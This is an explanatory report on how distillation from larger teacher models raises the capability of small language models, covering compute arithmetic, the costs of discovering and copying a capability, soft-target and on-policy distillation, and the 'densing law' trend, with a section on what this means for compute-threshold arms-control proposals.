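# Distillation and the rising capability of small language models

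## What distillation, capability density and cost floor mean

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Large models generally beat small ones of the same age, but small models now often match much larger ones released a year or two earlier. *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive* (Buntz, 2026) compares Qwen3.5-9B (9.65 billion parameters) with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (117 billion). The smaller model scored 81.7 against 80.1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 82.5 against 80.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. These differences are small enough to count as a tie, but Buntz ran the smaller model, slowly, from a portable drive plugged into a laptop, while the larger one needs a data-centre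 chip.

Developers report similar gains within their own product lines. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team found that Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters perform about as well as the previous generation's models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion, so the size needed for a given level of performance roughly halved in one generation. Google claims that its Gemma 4 models "outcompete models 20x [their] size", but this is Google's account of its own product, relayed in HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs*.

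Many of these small models learned from a larger model's outputs, which makes the trend hard to interpret. The minimum anyone must spend to obtain a given capability may be falling, or someone may still have to spend heavily to produce the capability before a small model can copy it cheaply. The difference hardly matters for summarising emails, but for a capability that could do serious harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into other people's computers, the two explanations lead to very different predictions about who will have it and when.

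### Teachers, students and base models

A base model has had general training on text, but its developer has not yet tuned it for particular uses. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. Those outputs can be finished answers, the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, or reasoning traces, which are the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer.

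Distillation often begins before the base model is complete. The Qwen team trained its Qwen3 base models on about 36 trillion tokens. By the team's account, earlier Qwen models generated trillions of those tokens in the form of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code. The smaller Qwen3 models then learned from larger ones during tuning. A "base" model can therefore already be partly distilled, so it is not always obvious which small models count as independent work.

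A model can also improve without a teacher if the task has a verifier, which is an automatic way to check whether an output is correct, such as a unit test or a known answer. The model can make many attempts and train on the ones that pass. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. It can be used as a teacher or as the starting point for a student, and its developer cannot take it back after release.

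Capability density measures a model's performance relative to its size. It is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to match the model's score, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores the same as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2.

### Counting compute and memory

Researchers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Two rules of thumb cover most purposes. They apply to a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. With N parameters and D training tokens:

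- training takes about 6ND FLOP;
- running takes about 2N FLOP per token.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived both figures in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which gives 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, or 4N, so the total is 6N. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the same reasoning for its language model estimates.

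Qwen3-32B has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. By the first rule, its general training took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the second, each token it processes in use takes 6.4 × 10¹⁰. The two rules together imply that a model has used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) therefore minimises the sum of the two. Overtraining, which means training a smaller model on far more text than would minimise training compute alone, is worthwhile mainly when the developer expects heavy use.

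The rules are approximations. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which are a noticeable share of a very small model with a large vocabulary. The rules also leave out the computation needed to look back over earlier text. In the standard design, this adds 2N multiplied by the length of the text and divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers the network uses to represent a token). For a width of 4,000, that adds about 2% at the 1,024 tokens they used and doubles the total computation at 48,000 tokens.

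Mixture-of-experts models need a further correction. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Two of the Qwen3 models have this design, with 128 experts per layer and 8 used for each token. The larger, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. The hardware has to hold all 235 billion in memory, since the next token may need any of them, but the computation for each token uses only the 22 billion.

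This can make "bigger" ambiguous. In the Qwen team's tests, the base version of that model beat the older, dense Qwen2.5-72B on every benchmark. It needs more than three times as much memory as the older model but less than a third of the compute per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is also a mixture-of-experts model, and only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters are active. Qwen3.5-9B needs much less memory than gpt-oss-120b, but probably no less compute per token.

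Memory also depends on how precisely the machine stores each parameter. Four billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 16 billion bits, or about 2 GB. Buntz's copy of Qwen3.5-9B took up around 19 GB, which is what 9.65 billion parameters need at 16 bits. Storing parameters less precisely differs from distillation because it shrinks a model without training a new one, though developers often use both. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports that the company PrismML cut a model with 27 billion parameters from about 54 GB to 3.9 GB by using roughly one bit per parameter. In PrismML's own evaluation, the smaller version kept 90% of the original's performance, with larger losses in image understanding, following instructions and using tools. A running model also needs memory for the text in progress. According to PrismML, an iPhone with 12 GB allows a single app only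 about 6 GB, which has to hold both the model and its working data.

### Four costs

"This capability now costs a thousand dollars" is a claim that can mean at least four things.

Discovery cost is the cost of producing a capability for the first time anywhere, and it should include failed experiments. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect the developers with the largest compute budgets to pay it in most cases. Better chips and algorithms let small developers reach last year's level of capability, but they also let large developers go further, so the large developers still reach new capabilities first.

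Independent reproduction cost is the cost of producing a known capability later without using a stronger model's outputs. It can fall very fast. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Such falls come partly from cheaper hardware and partly from algorithms that need fewer operations.

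Recent figures for language models are harder to interpret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match an earlier model's estimated capability with less training compute, and fits a line through them. The paper warns that a careless fit can produce an improvement of 5¹² times a year by annualising a fivefold saving made within a single month. Also, if the later model learned from a stronger model's outputs, some of the saving comes from copying, and comparing training compute alone does not show how much.

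Copying cost is what it takes to pass a capability to another model when a capable teacher, or a record of its outputs, is available. It is not always lower than the cost of ordinary training, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) sets out when distillation makes better use of compute. Copying is also limited by what there is to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two rival countries in which the trailing country progresses through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion shrinks as the gap closes. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind with 81% of its progress coming from diffusion, yet needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. The 81% is calculated from assumed inputs rather than measured, and diffusion here covers far more than distillation. Still, the example shows why it matters whether a fast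 follower is relying on diffusion or its own research.

Running cost is the hardware and compute needed to use a finished model. It depends partly on how much compute the user chooses to spend on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that spending more can make a model more capable, so a model that was cheap to train may match a more expensive one if its user pays more per question.

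A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. A laboratory trains a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and it is the first model to reliably find a certain class of software flaw. Trial runs and failures used as much compute as the final run. The model then writes a million worked solutions of 2,000 tokens each, and somebody trains an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters on them in a single pass. Suppose the student matches the teacher at this one task.

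| Cost | What it covers here | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Final run plus trials and failures | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Independent reproduction | Another laboratory, two years later, with better methods and no teacher (assumed) | 10²⁵ |
| Copying | Teacher writes the solutions, student trains on them | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Running | Student answers one question in 2,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹³ |

The student fits in 2 GB and runs on a phone, but its ability took 10²⁶ FLOP to develop. Copying that ability into the student took about 1/60,000 of the compute used to discover it, and nearly all of that went on generating the teacher's million solutions. If those solutions are already on the internet, training the next student takes only 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. These copying figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher and the student's base model.

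### A floor and the cheapest known method

A cost floor is the lowest possible cost of obtaining a capability by any method, including methods nobody has thought of. People can observe only the lowest cost among methods that have been tried, which sets an upper limit on the floor. The floor itself may be much lower. When a small model matches an old large one, the upper limit drops, but the floor counted in FLOP stays the same because a better method was possible all along. The floor also depends on what the developer starts with. Access to a teacher's outputs can lower the floor but cannot raise it, because the developer is free to ignore them.

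The upper limit has been dropping quickly. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, so the rate is very uncertain. These estimates don't justify assuming that the trend extends to arbitrarily small budgets. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), algorithmic progress so far has mostly helped large training runs. In the extreme version of its model, a better algorithm helps only developers with enough compute to exploit it, so capability at a fixed budget eventually stops rising. The paper also says that developers confined to small runs might find algorithms suited to them, as academic groups already do to some extent. The lack of a low-compute method today may partly reflect where well-funded laboratories have focused their research.

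### Why the difference matters

An agreement that monitors large training runs depends on dangerous systems continuing to need them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals that would ban training above some limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that such a limit holds only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and models below the limit stay harmless. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI) to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have far less to look for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with monitoring from 10²² and no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are high-end AI chips, outside monitored sites. The paper projects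 that if research continues, the compute needed for training will fall by a factor of three each year, and the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate. After three years the 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip, which is why the draft also restricts research. Even with that restriction, the copying job in the invented example, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would fall below the level at which monitoring begins.

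## How a small model is trained on a larger model's outputs

The invented software-flaw example used the simplest kind of distillation, training on text that the teacher wrote. A student can also learn to match the teacher's token probabilities, or write its own attempts for the teacher to score. The choice affects who can copy a capability, because each method needs different access to the teacher. Anyone who can buy a model's answers can train on them. Scoring a student's attempts normally requires access to the teacher's parameters, or to a service that reports its probabilities.

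### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The last layer of a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to match the probabilities of large ones. They worked on images and speech rather than text, but the last layer does the same job there. Their softmax includes a temperature, T:

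q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score for option i and q_i is its probability. The temperature T is normally 1, and higher values spread the probability more evenly. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 2.

Training needs a set of examples, which can be the teacher's own training data or unlabelled data. The teacher processes each example at a high temperature, and its probabilities become the student's "soft targets". The student processes the same example at the same temperature. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

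L = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

The soft-target loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the correct answers are known, Hinton and colleagues add the ordinary loss, −log q, where q is the student's probability for the correct answer at temperature 1. They usually give this loss a much lower weight. They also multiply the soft-target loss by T², because a higher temperature shrinks its effect on the parameters by about that factor. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

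An ordinary label identifies only the right answer, but the teacher's probabilities also rank the wrong ones. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a model has a very small chance of mistaking a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A student trained on these probabilities learns which categories resemble each other, so it learns more from each example and often needs fewer of them.

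Raising the temperature helps because a good teacher may assign tiny probabilities to wrong answers. For example, it might assign a handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. At temperature 1, both are too close to zero to affect the loss. At temperature 20, the same scores make the 3 half as probable as the correct answer and the 7 about a third as probable, so the student can learn the difference between them.

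Hinton and colleagues tested this on a standard set of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets at temperature 20. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the smaller network's solo training used none of the standard techniques against overfitting that were used to train the large network.

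In a second test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's examples. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. A student trained on a teacher's probabilities can therefore learn a skill that was left out of its examples.

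Soft targets lose their advantage when a very accurate and confident teacher makes them look like ordinary labels, as *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out. Raising the temperature helps, but a very small student may do worse if the temperature is too high. When Hinton and colleagues cut their student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which suggests that a student with little capacity does better when it ignores the least likely answers.

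Storing full soft targets is also a practical problem for language models. The vocabulary in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has 262,000 entries, so each token of text needs 262,000 numbers. At two bytes per number, the soft targets for the million solutions of 2,000 tokens in the software-flaw example would take up about a petabyte, compared with a few gigabytes for the text itself.

### Training on text the teacher wrote

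Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, showed that the text can be enough. They worked on machine translation, where a model produces a sentence one word at a time. They first applied soft targets to each word. But a translator's mistakes carry forward into the rest of the sentence, so they wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences:

L = −Σ_t q(t | s) log p(t | s)

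In Kim and Rush's notation, q is the teacher, p is the student, s is the source sentence, and the sum runs over every possible translation t. The number of possible translations grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute this sum. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single translation, ŷ, which they found by beam search, a procedure that keeps several promising partial sentences at each step. The loss then becomes −log p(ŷ | s), which is the ordinary training loss with the teacher's translation in place of a human one.

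The approximation worked in the German–English test, even though one such sentence held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. A student with two layers of 500 units roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000, and ran ten times faster. It also beat a student trained without distillation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 4.2 points when both picked the most likely word at each step and by 1.7 points with beam search. A plausible reason is that the teacher phrases things more consistently than human translators do, which gives a small model less to learn.

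Developers do much the same with today's language models. They give the teacher a prompt and train the student to predict each token of the teacher's response. This doesn't require the teacher's parameters or probabilities, and the two models can have different vocabularies. Developers can also keep using the responses after they lose access to the teacher. OpenThoughts-3, for example, is a public collection of reasoning prompts with responses by QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model.

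### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

If the teacher answers a maths problem with just "21", the student gets one or two tokens to learn from and has to produce the answer without writing down any steps. If the response is a trace of 2,000 tokens, the loss has 2,000 terms, each for a step small enough to imitate. The student then writes out similar steps when someone uses it, which by the 2N rule takes about 2,000 times as much compute as a one-token answer. So part of what a student learns from traces is to use more compute on each question, which raises its running cost.

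The best-known example of this training with little data is s1 (2025), which fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The Qwen model improved markedly at competition mathematics. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the model had probably learned most of what it needed during general training, and the traces taught it to work through problems at length.

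Small models seem to gain less from so little data. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports on Gemma-3-4B base models trained on the s1 questions with responses from other teachers. Before this training, the base model scored 38.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 23.6% on the harder MATH500.

| Teacher | Reasoning traces | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.1% | 23.6% |
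| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 53.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 51.8% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Nvidia's version) | No | 50.6% | 27.4% |

The students trained with traces did best, but only by one to three points, and the traces may not explain even that gap, because the teachers also differed. The Llama model may well have included some reasoning in its ordinary responses. Most of the gain came from having a teacher at all, and a teacher with 8 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 117 billion.

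Training on more traces improves the small model, with diminishing returns. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reported that Qwen3-8B-Base scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, after training on 400,000 OpenThoughts-3 prompts. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose by about the same amount each time the number of prompts doubled. If that continued, reaching 70% would take around 2 million prompts.

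Training on a teacher's text requires a lot of data and has two other known weaknesses. First, students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy; Thinking Machines Lab cites a 2023 paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, as evidence. Second, the text contains only situations that the teacher encounters, and the student may encounter others.

### How errors compound

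A student model trained only on its teacher's text gets no training in continuing from its own mistakes. Once it makes a mistake that the teacher wouldn't, it has to continue from text that differs from its training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

A simple calculation shows why this is worse in long texts. Suppose the student makes an error once in every 10,000 tokens on average and never recovers, so that everything after the error is off course. The expected number of tokens off course is about 190 in a 2,000-token response and about 700 in a 4,000-token response. Doubling the length almost quadruples the number because a longer text has more chances for an error and more text after it. If the student recovered at once, the average would be less than one token in either case. Real students sometimes recover, so 190 and 700 are worst-case figures, but reasoning traces often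 run to many thousands of tokens.

### Letting the student write and the teacher score

On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on its own text. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for how a system chooses its actions, which here are tokens.) Two papers from 2023 developed it for language models: MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, and *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, by Agarwal and colleagues, whose method is known as GKD. In Thinking Machines Lab's version, each round has three steps:

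1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given to each token at that point.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the penalty is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. The average of this penalty over the student's text is called the reverse KL divergence.

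KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it depends on which set comes first. With p for the teacher and q for the student:

- forward KL is Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), which weights each option by how often the teacher would choose it;
- reverse KL is Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i), which weights each option by how often the student would choose it.

Matching the teacher's soft targets minimises forward KL, because forward KL differs from the cross-entropy in Hinton and colleagues' loss only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. Training on text sampled from the teacher also minimises forward KL, on average.

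The two directions give different results when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Suppose a teacher is about to solve a quadratic equation. It is equally willing to factorise or to use the formula, and very occasionally it writes nonsense. Two imperfect students might look like this:

| | Factorise | Use the formula | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
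| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Student B | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL favours student A, which still uses both good methods but writes nonsense 40% of the time. Reverse KL favours student B, which almost never uses one of them but is as reliable as the teacher. B is clearly better for solving problems, but its lack of variety might matter more for a task such as writing fiction.

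Developers who work with full probabilities often save memory by comparing only the most likely tokens. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that forward KL then uses the teacher's most likely tokens, while reverse KL uses the student's, so the two losses differ even when the text and models are the same.

Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of a teacher model scoring the tokens in a student's response. The question is about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the correct answer is zero because they melt. A student with 4 billion parameters treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, which has 235 billion parameters, gave the largest penalties to tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed from what the student had already written. Marking the answer right or wrong would not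 have identified where the reasoning failed.

Scoring also takes little compute. The smaller student model generates the response, which is the slow part, and the teacher processes the whole response in a single pass. The response doesn't have to be complete, since each token gets its own score.

### Where on-policy distillation fails

The teacher can score only what the student writes, so its preference for a method has no effect if the student never tries that method. Developers therefore usually begin with the teacher's text, which introduces new methods, and switch to the student's own text afterwards. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes how to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from one with 30 billion. The student first learns from 20,000 of the teacher's solutions, with a loss that combines forward KL and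 ordinary cross-entropy. It then makes four attempts at each of 50,000 other prompts and trains on those attempts with reverse KL.

Facts are a related difficulty, since a student can't guess a fact that it hasn't been trained on. Thinking Machines Lab wanted Qwen3-8B to answer questions about its internal company documents. Ordinary training on a mixture of documents and chat supplied the knowledge, raising the model's score on those questions from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then restored most of the lost instruction-following, bringing that score to 83%, and the knowledge score rose to 41%.

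A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation depends on two conditions: the student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities beyond what the student met in training. A higher benchmark score does not guarantee this. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier findings on distillation in general that a teacher's fit to the task matters more than its benchmark score, and that a student can get worse if the teacher is too far ahead of it. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly concludes that what counts is the part of the teacher's knowledge the student can absorb. If this is right, a very small model can't learn everything a frontier model knows by training on its outputs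 for longer, and a developer may need a chain of intermediate teachers.

The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) reviews a paper which found that scoring one token at a time is brittle over long tasks, even though those are the tasks where a model should benefit most from learning from its own mistakes.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, with a verifier in place of the teacher. The drawback is that a response of several thousand tokens earns a single mark, right or wrong. The Qwen team compared the two methods on its 8-billion-parameter model, starting from a version that had already trained on teachers' text. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the results:

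| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Unreported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher on both tests and used a tenth of the GPU hours. Its lead on AIME'24 is equivalent to about two problems out of 30, but the team averaged 64 attempts at each problem, so a single lucky attempt doesn't explain it. The reduction in GPU hours is much larger than the gain in scores and is the more important result.

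The 1,800 hours do not include the time spent training the teacher. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the largest models went through four stages of tuning, two of which used reinforcement learning. In one of those two, 170 training steps on 3,995 problems with verifiers raised the flagship model's AIME'24 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. The smaller models skipped the four stages and learned from the models that had completed them, so only the teachers needed reinforcement learning.

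The Qwen team also reports that distillation improved Pass@64 in preliminary experiments. Pass@64 counts a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds, so the improvement suggests that the students became able to solve problems they couldn't solve before, rather than only becoming more consistent on those they could sometimes solve already.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the comparison with its own tools. It took the Qwen3-8B-Base model that had reached 60% on AIME'24 and raised its score to 70% with about 150 steps of on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts. The student and teacher together used 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The company estimates that reaching 70% by training on more of the teacher's text instead would take 9 times as much compute if the text already existed and 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate it.

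Those multiples need some care. The baseline is the extrapolation to 2 million prompts, which nobody ran. They also leave out the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. Counting those, teacher included, on-policy distillation takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and the text-only route about 6.1 × 10²¹, so the saving over the whole process is a factor of about four. And although the company counted compute as if the teacher were Qwen3-32B, it actually used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. The student was learning from a model of its own size that had been through more training. (The Qwen team had made that teacher by distilling from larger models.)

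In another experiment, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. Reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps to reach its final level, and the copy reached it in fewer than 10. Each step also used less compute, and the company estimates that the copy needed 50 to 100 times less compute in total. Its explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for strategies that work, while a student needs to learn only the strategy that the search found.

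Student and teacher had the same design and starting point, so a better base model or architecture can't explain the saving. This makes it an unusually clean comparison of discovery and copying, though it covers only one model, one subject and the last stage of training. By the 6ND rule, general training of an 8-billion-parameter model on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute of the on-policy run that reached 70%. Both discovery and copying depended on that earlier training.

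In a further run, the company trained the student on 5,120 of its own attempts at a single maths prompt, a question about a limit. The student still came close to the teacher's score on AIME'24. Most of the information had to come from the teacher's scoring of those attempts, because the prompt contained almost none. Someone with access to a capable teacher's probabilities may not need a good collection of problems.

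### What developers disclose about their small models

The Qwen team trained six Qwen3 student models in two phases. Five were dense models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the sixth was a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. The students first trained on responses from teacher models, some with reasoning traces and some without. They then generated their own responses, and the team trained them to match the token probabilities of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B by minimising KL divergence. According to the survey of on-policy distillation, the team's report doesn't specify how it approximated this comparison across the vocabulary.

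The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on the team's image-and-text models, describes the same two phases for the lightweight versions. Qwen3.5-9B, the 2026 model that tied with gpt-oss-120b, may have been trained in a similar way, but this is an inference from its predecessors. In June 2026, Thinking Machines Lab updated its public recipes to use Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and Qwen3.5-9B-Base as the student, because it had retired the older Qwen3 models from its service.

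Google says much less about Gemma 4. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, from July 2026, never mentions a teacher or distillation. It says that general training and later tuning were similar to Gemma 3's, and the abstract of the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says those models "are trained with distillation". Gemma 4 therefore probably had a teacher, but neither report says which model it was or how much text it generated. The Gemma 4 report also mentions removing unsafe "model outputs" and cases of mistaken self-identification from the tuning data, which suggests that some of the data came from language models.

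The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, uses 2.3 billion "effective" parameters out of about 5 billion, and most of the rest are lookup tables for tokens. Google says it roughly matches Gemma 3 27B. E2B scores 37.5% on the AIME 2026 maths problems, against 20.8% for the older model, but 60.0% against 67.6% on the broad MMLU-Pro exam. Gemma 4 writes reasoning traces before it answers, which Gemma 3 did not, so some of the improvement in maths probably comes from extra compute per question. Google has not published enough to show how much of the rest came from a teacher model and how much from better data or design.

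## How capability per parameter is measured, and how fast it has risen

Google's comparison of E2B with Gemma 3 27B involves two models from one company. Tracking a trend across many developers requires a common scale. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposed one for large language models (LLMs), called capability density. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores the same as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has an effective parameter size of 12 billion and a density of 3 (12 billion divided by 4 billion).

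The researchers have to estimate the 12 billion figure from a curve, because nobody has trained a reference model at every possible size.

### From a test score to an effective size

Xiao and colleagues trained six very small models, with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, on the data behind MiniCPM-3-4B, a small open-weight model. They trained each size on several amounts of text, from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and fitted this formula to the results:

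L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and L is the loss on the answers to test questions. For most questions, the answer includes worked steps written by GPT-4o. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the model trains on more text.

They used loss because models this small mostly guess on the tests, so their scores show very little. To connect loss to scores, the researchers turned to larger, well-trained MiniCPM-3 models and their partly trained versions, with 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

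S = c / (1 + exp(−γ(L − l))) + d

Here S is the test score, d is roughly what guessing would earn, and c + d is the highest score the curve allows. The constant l is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, and γ sets its steepness. (γ has to be negative, so that a lower loss gives a higher score.)

To calculate any other model's effective parameter size, the researchers need only its score. They use the second formula in reverse to convert the score to a loss, then the first in reverse to convert the loss to a size. The first formula has two unknowns, parameter count (N) and training tokens (D), so they fix D at 1 trillion. Effective parameter size is therefore the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to get the same score.

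As an example with invented numbers, suppose random guessing scores 25%, the maximum score is 95%, l is 0.6 and γ is −8. Suppose also that a is 490, α is 0.3, and the data term bD^(−β) is 0.1 at 1 trillion tokens. A score of 65% then corresponds to a loss of 0.564. Subtracting the data term leaves 0.464, which corresponds to a reference model with 12 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model with that score therefore has an effective size of 12 billion and a density of 3. If it had scored 60%, its effective size would be 9.4 billion and its density 2.3.

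### The trend

Xiao and colleagues applied this method to 29 open-weight base models, starting with Meta's Llama-1 from February 2023. They used five benchmarks: MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), BBH (logic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks). Llama-1 had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density at each date:

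ln(ρ_max) = At + B

With t in days, A was about 0.0073, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / A, or 95 days. The paper's headline figure of 3.3 months appears to come from rounding A to 0.007.

A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, this version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, almost the same as the earlier estimate from fewer models.

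If density doubles every 3.5 months, it increases 10.8-fold in a year, so a score that takes 70 billion parameters today would take about 6.5 billion a year later. A slightly shorter doubling time of 95 days would lower that to 4.9 billion.

The prediction of a 6.5-billion-parameter equivalent holds only if the 70-billion-parameter model was among the densest of its time and next year's best density is achievable at 6.5 billion parameters, because the line tracks the densest model at each date, whatever its size. Very large models often have low density. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B was one of the best open-weight models available but not the densest, because developers can rarely afford to train a model that size fully. A small model can therefore overtake a much larger, low-density one very quickly, even if the best density has not risen much.

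The Qwen models allow a rough check of the 3.5-month doubling time within one company. Between the releases of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025, the size needed for a given level of performance roughly halved, so density roughly doubled in seven months. With a 3.5-month doubling time, it would have increased about fourfold. One product line is a small sample, and different benchmarks would give different answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that 3.5 months is not a safe planning figure for any particular developer.

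The trend also can't continue indefinitely at a fixed score. At that rate, density would double 12.6 times between February 2023 and October 2026, increasing about 6,000-fold. The largest Llama-1 model had 65 billion parameters, so its equivalent today would have about 11 million. Two of the reference models have 5 million and 31 million parameters, and models of that size mostly guess on these tests. Either growth has slowed at the easier levels of performance, or it continues only at higher ones.

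Capability per parameter does not rise for everything a model does. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found no measurable increase over time in how many obscure facts a model recalls per parameter.

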